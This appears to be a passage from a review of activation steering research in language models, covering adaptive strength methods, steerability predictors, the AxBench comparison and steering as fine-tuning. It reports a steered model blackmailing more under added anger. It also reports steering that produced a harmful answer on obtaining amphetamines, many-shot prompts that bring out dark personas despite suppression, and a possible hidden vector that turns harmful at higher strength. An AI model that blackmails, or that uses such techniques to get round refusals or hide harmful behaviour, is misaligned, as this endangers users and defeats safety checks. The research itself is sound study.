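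Other rules set the strength based on the model's output or the position in the answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes one that compares the next-word probabilities with and without a strong push, and steers only weakly if they barely differ. Hsu and colleagues point out that this requires running the model twice for every token. It takes less computation to steer only the first few tokens, or even just the last token of the prompt, or to let the strength fade as the answer gets longer. This can work because each new word depends on the earlier ones, so an answer that starts in a certain style tends to continue in it.

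### Staying within the range of normal activations

Strong steering can produce abnormal activations. To avoid this, *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pushes each activation as far as possible without leaving the region where activations with the desired behaviour normally lie.

They collect prompts that do and don't already produce the behaviour, and record the activation at the last token of each. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. They use principal component analysis to reduce the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variation. In this smaller space, they measure how far an activation is from the average of the prompts with the behaviour, giving more weight to directions in which those prompts vary little. They set the boundary of the region at the distance that contains 95% of those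 prompts. The highest allowed strength is the solution of a quadratic equation, so the method needs no search while the model runs. It skips layers where the vector separates the two sets of prompts poorly.

Suppose each activation is reduced to one score, and prompts with the behaviour score 10 on average, with 95% of them between 6 and 14. The rule moves each activation's score to 14, so it adds 12 to a score of 2, adds 5 to a score of 9, and subtracts 2 from a score of 16.

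Vogels and colleagues compared the method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an older adaptive method based on a probe's estimate of error. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A positive score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative one is the share of good answers that it spoiled. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more natural text. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

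| Method | Score, seven short-answer tests | Score, three open-ended tests | Perplexity, open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

MERA did well on the short answers but often broke down in longer ones. In one example, it was meant to make a model answer a question about faking symptoms to get amphetamines, but the model soon began repeating fragments such as "Here". With In-Distribution Steering, the model gave a fluent, harmful answer. MERA kept pushing strongly across layers and tokens, which does little damage when the model has to produce only one token.

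The new method's advantage over fixed strengths is harder to interpret. On the open-ended refusal test, a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.84, almost the same as the new method's 0.86, and gave more natural text. The new method did far better on the other two tests, but it also steered much more strongly on them. On Gemma 2 2B, its strength averaged over layers and tokens was 0.21 and 0.33 on these tests, compared with 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. Its average on the refusal test was only 0.12. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steering more strongly rather than from adapting to each input. Comparing the method with a fixed strength tuned for each behaviour would help separate these two effects.

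Adaptive methods also have settings to choose. Vogels and colleagues had to choose the 95% boundary, the 40% of variation and the cut-off for skipping layers. They used the same values in all their main experiments, which is more convenient than finding a new strength for every model and concept.

### When examples in the prompt push as well

The text a model has already read also affects how much steering it takes to change its behaviour. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, so a long enough series of harmful questions with harmful answers can get a model to answer another harmful question. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the effects of examples and steering vectors add up in a simple way.

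They work with the odds of a concept, meaning the probability that the model follows it divided by the probability that it doesn't. With *N* examples and a steering strength of α, their formula is

log(odds) = *a*α + *b* + *cN*ᵏ

Here *b* is the model's starting tendency, *a* is the effect of the vector and *c* is the effect of the examples. The exponent *k* is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The researchers describe steering as changing the model's prior belief in a concept (where "belief" means only a probability) and examples as adding evidence for it.

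Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is −6, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.5. With no examples, a strength of 1 raises the log-odds from −6 to −4, and the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%. After 16 examples, the same strength raises the log-odds from −2 to 0, and the probability from 12% to 50%. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases, but the second rise has far more effect on what the model writes. This might also explain why the strength that worked in the Eiffel Tower experiment depended on the question, since different questions start from different odds.

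The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the concept to become more likely than not. In this example, it takes 36 without steering, 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Near these points, a slightly stronger push or a few more examples can change the model's behaviour abruptly, even though the log-odds change smoothly. Tracking the log-odds could therefore give earlier warning of the change than only counting bad answers, which may give little.

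To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain statements. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions, answered in the persona of a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three others. They fitted the four numbers for each persona, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

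These correlations are very high, but the task was favourable. The model chose between yes and no, and the researchers averaged over 100 prompts for each number of examples, so the formula describes average behaviour better than any single answer. They also had to fit it separately for each model and persona, so it can't predict the crossover for a new persona without some measurements. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

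The formula also fails at high strengths. For psychopathy and the other two "dark" personas, it held between about −3 and 3. For the two nihilistic ones, it held only between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond some limit, the answers moved towards a 50% chance of yes or no, however many examples the prompt contained. This fits the theory that the steering vector outweighs the prompt at extreme strengths.

Within the working range, a vector that suppresses a persona delays it but doesn't rule it out. In the case above, a strength of −1 raises the number of examples needed to bring out the persona from 36 to 64. A developer who tested that strength only on short prompts would see it work and could miss that a long enough prompt overcomes it.

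## Where the comparison with a volume knob fails

Steering vectors only sometimes behave like a volume knob. A volume knob works on every song, changes only the loudness, and has more of the same effect the further you turn it. There is also no better way to change the volume.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that strengthens a behaviour on average can weaken it on many individual inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and concluded that current steering vectors "are not a panacea". They pointed out that developers will want to steer models towards behaviour the models do not normally show, which may be where the vectors are least dependable.

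Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. Every question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, and the matching answer is "yes". The researchers made a difference-in-means vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question they calculated

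*m* = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. If steering raises *m*, the matching answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

On average *m* rose, but it fell on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the behaviour that steered most reliably to 50% for the least reliable. An average can hide these drops. If steering adds 2 to *m* on two questions out of three and subtracts 1 on the third, the average effect is still +1.

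In the one-third figure, a fall of 0.01 counts as much as a fall of 5. Many of these falls may have been too small to change the answer, so the figure does not mean that a third of the answers got worse. It also comes from a single model released in 2023.

Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 (almost a right angle) and 0.86. Yet they worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the prompts therefore seems unlikely to make a difficult behaviour steerable, although reading a different token did so for many of the 512 concepts.

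### Predicting which vectors will work

The researchers found a warning sign in the training data, which is disagreement between the example pairs. Each pair gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which points roughly the same way as both. If the pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0), about 72 degrees away from each. This average describes neither pair well, and there is little reason to expect it to work on a new one. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose differences agreed with the average.

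In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several such measures on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖*μ*‖² / (*S*⁺ + *S*⁻)

Here *μ* is the difference in means. *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the spreads of the activations with and without the behaviour, each calculated by summing the variances of all the numbers in the activation. In the three-number example at the start, *μ* was (3, 0, 4), with a squared length of 25. If *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are both 5, the ratio is 25/(5 + 5) = 2.5 and the groups are fairly distinct. If both are 50, the ratio is 0.25 and the groups overlap heavily.

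Across 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which the researchers defined as how fast *m* rises with steering strength. The correlation was still 0.74 after they allowed for differences between datasets or between layers. Part of it could arise because a longer *μ* gives a bigger push at the same strength unless it is rescaled. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement between individual differences and their average, which doesn't depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well.

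To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known "true" direction plus random amounts of other features. The ratio correlated strongly with how close the difference in means was to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. This suggests that a vector from poorly separated examples fails because it points in the wrong direction.

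Braun, in a thesis on the same 36 behaviours, favours another explanation: many behaviours do not lie along a straight line, so always adding the same vector is too simple for them. Better examples would help if the earlier explanation is right, but not if this one is. Braun and colleagues' vectors hardly changed when they drew a new sample of several hundred examples, so collecting more of the same examples probably wouldn't help. Cleaner examples might, if all the current ones share the same irrelevant difference. Neither study settles the question, and both relied on multiple-choice tests, so good separation may not predict whether a model still writes fluently.

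A third predictor uses the model's own output step. A model normally converts only the last layer's activation into word probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to an activation from any layer, a technique called the logit lens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa defines a concept's linear accessibility at a given layer as the share of prompts on which the logit lens gives the correct next word. For each of 24 concepts, Billa compared the highest linear accessibility at any layer with the largest increase in the intended word's probability under steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models.

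The reason is fairly direct. If *C* is the conversion from activations to word scores and *d* is the steering vector, then approximately

*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*)

Steering therefore helps if *C*(*d*) gives a high score to the intended word. High accessibility means the model already represents the concept in a form the output step can use, so a difference in means is likely to meet this condition. Concepts about which continent a place belongs to had an accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the intended word's probability by up to 77 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Concepts about odd and even numbers had an accessibility below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

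A concept can also be present in a form that the output step can't decode. For geography questions on a small Gemma model, the logit lens was right 28% of the time at its best layer, while a small trained network recovered every answer. Billa suggests that simple steering fails in such cases but that a more complex method might work. The test can be run on a small model first to save compute, since accessibility in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen predicted steering on the larger Llama with a correlation of 0.85.

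These high correlations depend on testing concepts in similar ways. All 24 concepts had two possible one-word answers, similar prompts and balanced groups. Across five more varied kinds of task, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The measure may also be a poor guide to steering personas or moods. Accessibility was zero in the first 16 layers of the small Gemma model for all five kinds of task, but researchers have often steered such traits from middle layers, where later layers can still turn the change into suitable words.

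### One vector, several effects

A vector that moves the intended trait may also move others, as when a gender feature in Claude raised age bias. What looks like one trait can also turn out to be two. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of extracting vectors on four open models. It added the same vectors at the same strengths while a model answered a questionnaire about risk-taking and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models said about risk and what they did. A developer who steered a model towards caution and checked the result with a questionnaire could therefore be badly misled.

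### Four behaviours from one direction

Turning a knob should also change only the strength of its effect, not the kind of effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) showed that a steering vector can change the kind of effect it has as you scale it. Hewitt starts from two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic made in 2024. The first is that a concept's intensity corresponds to distance along its direction. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts, so that "feedback" plus "informal writing style" gives informally written feedback.

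Hewitt countered the first claim by training a single vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths, and only that behaviour. One of the four was writing with a negative sentiment. Hewitt countered the second claim by training two vectors that each produced a different behaviour. Adding them together produced a third behaviour unrelated to either.

Hewitt made these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector's numbers to make example answers more likely. The training also penalized large changes to the model's word probabilities.

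A network can respond this way because its layers do more than add and multiply. Many of its units give zero until their input passes some threshold. Suppose three such units read the strength *s* of a push, and a later layer combines them as

max(0, *s* − 3) − 2 max(0, *s* − 4) + max(0, *s* − 5)

The result is zero up to a strength of 3, rises to 1 at a strength of 4, and falls back to zero at 5 and above. A behaviour that depended on it would appear only near 4, and other units could do the same for another behaviour near 8. Similarly, if *x* and *y* are the amounts of two vectors, a unit that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1.5) gives zero when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1. These examples only illustrate what such units can do, but a real model has thousands of these units in every layer.

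The obvious objection is that nobody would find these vectors in normal use. An optimiser has a lot of freedom when it can adjust several thousand numbers, and Hewitt used it to search for something strange. A difference in means at least comes from activations the model produced while reading ordinary text.

Hewitt disagrees that averaging makes a steering vector more natural than training it by gradient descent. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and trained vectors usually steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

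The request for a definition is fair, but the point about performance is weaker, because a vector can be very good at producing a behaviour without being the pattern the model uses for it. The usual candidates for a natural vector also don't match one another. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features and looked for the matching feature among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time for each of four steering methods. The vectors, the features or the features' labels could be wrong, but anyone who calls both kinds of direction natural has to explain the mismatch.

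Hewitt's experiments prove that such directions exist in commonly used models, so a direction does not always keep one meaning at every strength, and the effects of two working vectors do not always combine. The experiments do not show that an ordinary vector for cheerfulness or fear of insects behaves this way. In tests of ordinary vectors, average star ratings rose smoothly with steering strength in the *Science* study, while blackmail by Claude rose and then fell as Anthropic's researchers added more anger. Neither vector switched to an unrelated behaviour.

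Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to safety work relying on linearity. The objection seems right, especially for vectors from an unknown source. Someone could presumably train a vector that makes a model more polite at the advertised strength but causes harmful behavior at twice that strength. Testing the vector only at the advertised strength would not reveal this.

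### AxBench

Even a well-behaved vector might be a poor choice if prompting the model worked better. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* in January 2025 to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. They took sets of 500 concept descriptions from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary answers.

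The steered model then had to follow ten everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2, using the scheme that Louapre later borrowed for the Eiffel Tower experiment. The researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. (Jørgensen and Hansen describe the benchmark as using one strength for all concepts, but Wu and colleagues report a separate choice for each.)

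For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and that instruction was placed before the user's request. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the user asks how to make a cake, and the added instruction calls for references to programming even where they are irrelevant.

The table averages the scores over two sets of 500 concepts for each model, except that full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts per set:

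| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a single trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

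Prompting far outperformed difference in means and SAE features on both models. It beat the best trained method only on the larger model, which was much better at following the added instruction. Prompting's advantage may therefore grow with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Whether fine-tuning beat steering depends on how steering is defined. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT as a fine-tuning method because it involves training, but it changes activations, not the model's parameters. Ostermann and colleagues count LoReFT's family of methods as steering. By their definition, the best steering method in the table equalled prompting on the small model and beat LoRA on both models.

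The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts, scoring 0.94 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was among the worst for steering. The SAE features did poorly at both, possibly in part because of their automatic labels. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so the feature the benchmark used for steering may not have represented the concept in its label.

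Jørgensen and Hansen complain instead that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This matters for judging how well SAEs capture what happens inside a model, but much less to someone who just wants an answer that mentions baseball, because the training has already been done and an instruction takes little effort to write.

### Narrowing the gap

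Later work suggests that the original scores understated what trained vectors can do. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* points to the training examples. *AxBench* matched each concept to text, code or mathematics and drew training instructions only from that category. A vector for a programming concept was therefore trained on programming requests but tested on everyday ones. Prompting needs no training examples, so this mismatch couldn't affect it. For the newer Gemma 3 models, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* drew the training instructions from the text category instead, to strengthen its own methods.

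Choosing features by their effect on the output also helped, and Arad and colleagues nearly tripled the SAE scores this way. In layer 31 of the larger Gemma, these features scored higher than every other method that steered with activations, and in layer 20 they scored 91% as high as the best of those methods.

The most direct attempt to catch up with prompting copies what a prompt does. Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte start *Steer Like the LLM* from the observation that an instruction can influence the answer only by changing the activations. They have a model write an answer with the instruction in its prompt, then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the two sets of activations shows how hard the prompt pushed at each token. They then train a replacement for the instruction:

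*h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *v*

The vector *v* sets the direction of the push, and the learned numbers *w* and *b* set its strength based on the activation. A token that scores below the threshold gets no push. The researchers can also train the replacement only on answers in which the prompt worked, so it could become better than the prompt. The replacement compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and in persona tests, and it did better than existing steering methods, particularly when only coherent answers counted.

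In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA on 500 concepts with the small Gemma. The name suggests that a shift adapter adds a learned offset, much like a steering vector. Both scores are higher than the 0.71 that prompting got in the original comparison, but they come from a separate experiment, so they don't prove that either method now beats prompting. Prompting might also still score higher on a larger model. But LoRA scored more than 40% higher than it originally had, which suggests that Wu and colleagues had not found the best settings for their trained methods.

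Difference in means has not improved in this way, and many of the experiments on moods, traits and biases still use it. Good results from trained vectors are not a reason to be more confident in vectors made by this simpler method.

### When steering beats asking

Steering has also outperformed prompting in some comparisons outside *AxBench*. It reduced Mistral 7B's bias scores more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did, and one steering method produced the intended emotions in Qwen3-8B more strongly than a prompt did. Both models were small, however. Steering has a clearer advantage when prompting doesn't work at all, for example because a model has learned to refuse. Adding a vector during fine-tuning prevented some unwanted traits that no instruction could elicit.

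Another case is the worked examples people often show a model when a task is hard to describe. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who converted such examples into a vector and added the vector instead. This worked as well as the examples or better, and took less computation because the model no longer had to read them with every request.

These cases have little in common with the *AxBench* task, which is to mention a concept that is easy to name in a sentence. The methods might rank differently on a benchmark of behaviours that are hard to put into words or that models tend to refuse. For a request that a model can interpret correctly and won't refuse, it still makes sense to try a prompt first. Writing one takes almost no effort, and the user can specify exactly what they want, which a vector doesn't allow.

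### Steering as a kind of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues argue that asking which method is best is too narrow. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, which includes steering as well as prompting and fine-tuning. They recommend changing the model's parameters when the new behaviour should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting for quick experiments, and steering when the new behaviour should be temporary or depend on the situation.

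Ostermann and colleagues also rate the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, generalisation, side effects, cost and how easily someone can undo the change. They give difference-based steering a plus for reliability, but give prompting only a mixed rating because its results depend on wording. The plus is hard to reconcile with Braun and colleagues' finding that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and this one looks too generous. Their definition of adaptation requires a method to work reliably, so only some steering vectors would qualify.

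The mathematics gives their argument better support. Part of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W* and may add a constant *b*. Adding α*v* to the constant has exactly the same effect as steering the output by α*v* at every token. Changing the weights can do something similar. If *W* becomes *W* + *vu*ᵀ, where *u* is another list of numbers, the output becomes

*Wx* + *b* + (*u* · *x*)*v*

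This is steering along *v* with a strength of *u* · *x*, which varies with the input. LoRA adds a small number of such terms, so with eight of them it amounts to eight steering vectors at that point in the network, each with a strength that depends on the input in its own way. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which steering can reproduce fine-tuning more generally, using an approximation that holds for small changes.

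Some fine-tuning works even more simply. Models sometimes learn a general lesson from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data and apply it to different kinds of questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many published examples of this, LoRA had in effect added one constant steering vector. Training such a vector directly, without LoRA, produced the same kind of generalisation.

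People can easily mistake steering for a different technique, as a widely shared experiment from autumn 2026 shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, better at mathematics by writing a program that edited its weights without any training. The researchers who reported this presented it as a new way of programming neural networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit was equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the activation. Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, so it wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to build a direction. Once the researchers recognised the edit as steering, they could improve it by training the part that sets the steering strength.
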